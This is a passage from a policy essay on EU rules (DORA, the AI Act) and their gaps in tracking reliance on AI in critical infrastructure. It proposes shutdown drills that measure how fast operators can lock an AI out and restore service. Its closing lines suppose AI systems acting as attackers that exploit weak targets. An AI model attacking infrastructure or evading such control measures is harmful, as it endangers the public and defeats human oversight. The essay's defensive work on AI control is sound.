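European rules on technology suppliers come closer to what is needed. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks in the European Union to keep a register of their technology contracts, including how hard it would be to replace the suppliers behind critical services. If the registers also listed the AI model behind each service, regulators could see when many banks with seemingly different suppliers relied on the same model.

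The EU's AI Act will go further in some industries. It treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers will have to keep records of what these systems do and design them so that a person can step in and stop them. An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

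Even when the Act applies, it has gaps as a warning system. Its list of critical infrastructure leaves out payment settlement. An AI that advises a president would escape the Act's duties, and one that advises a grid operator without being a safety component might too. Companies will register critical infrastructure systems with national authorities rather than in the EU's public database. This is sensible for security, but outsiders won't be able to follow the trend in their use.

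Regulators could measure control more directly by timing how long the owner of each critical service takes to lock the AI out, and then how long it takes to restore the service without it. An insurer whose AI handles 80% of claims would score well if it could withdraw access in a minute and bring in temporary staff within two weeks, while a clearing house whose AI does 5% of the work would score badly if none of its staff could do that 5%. The only reliable way to get these numbers is to switch the AI off, first in a test system and later in the real one for an hour when demand is low.

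Such drills would cost money and occasionally go wrong. Publishing results for each service would show attackers, human or AI, which targets are weakest, so regulators would probably have to publish only totals and keep the details where an AI couldn't read them.
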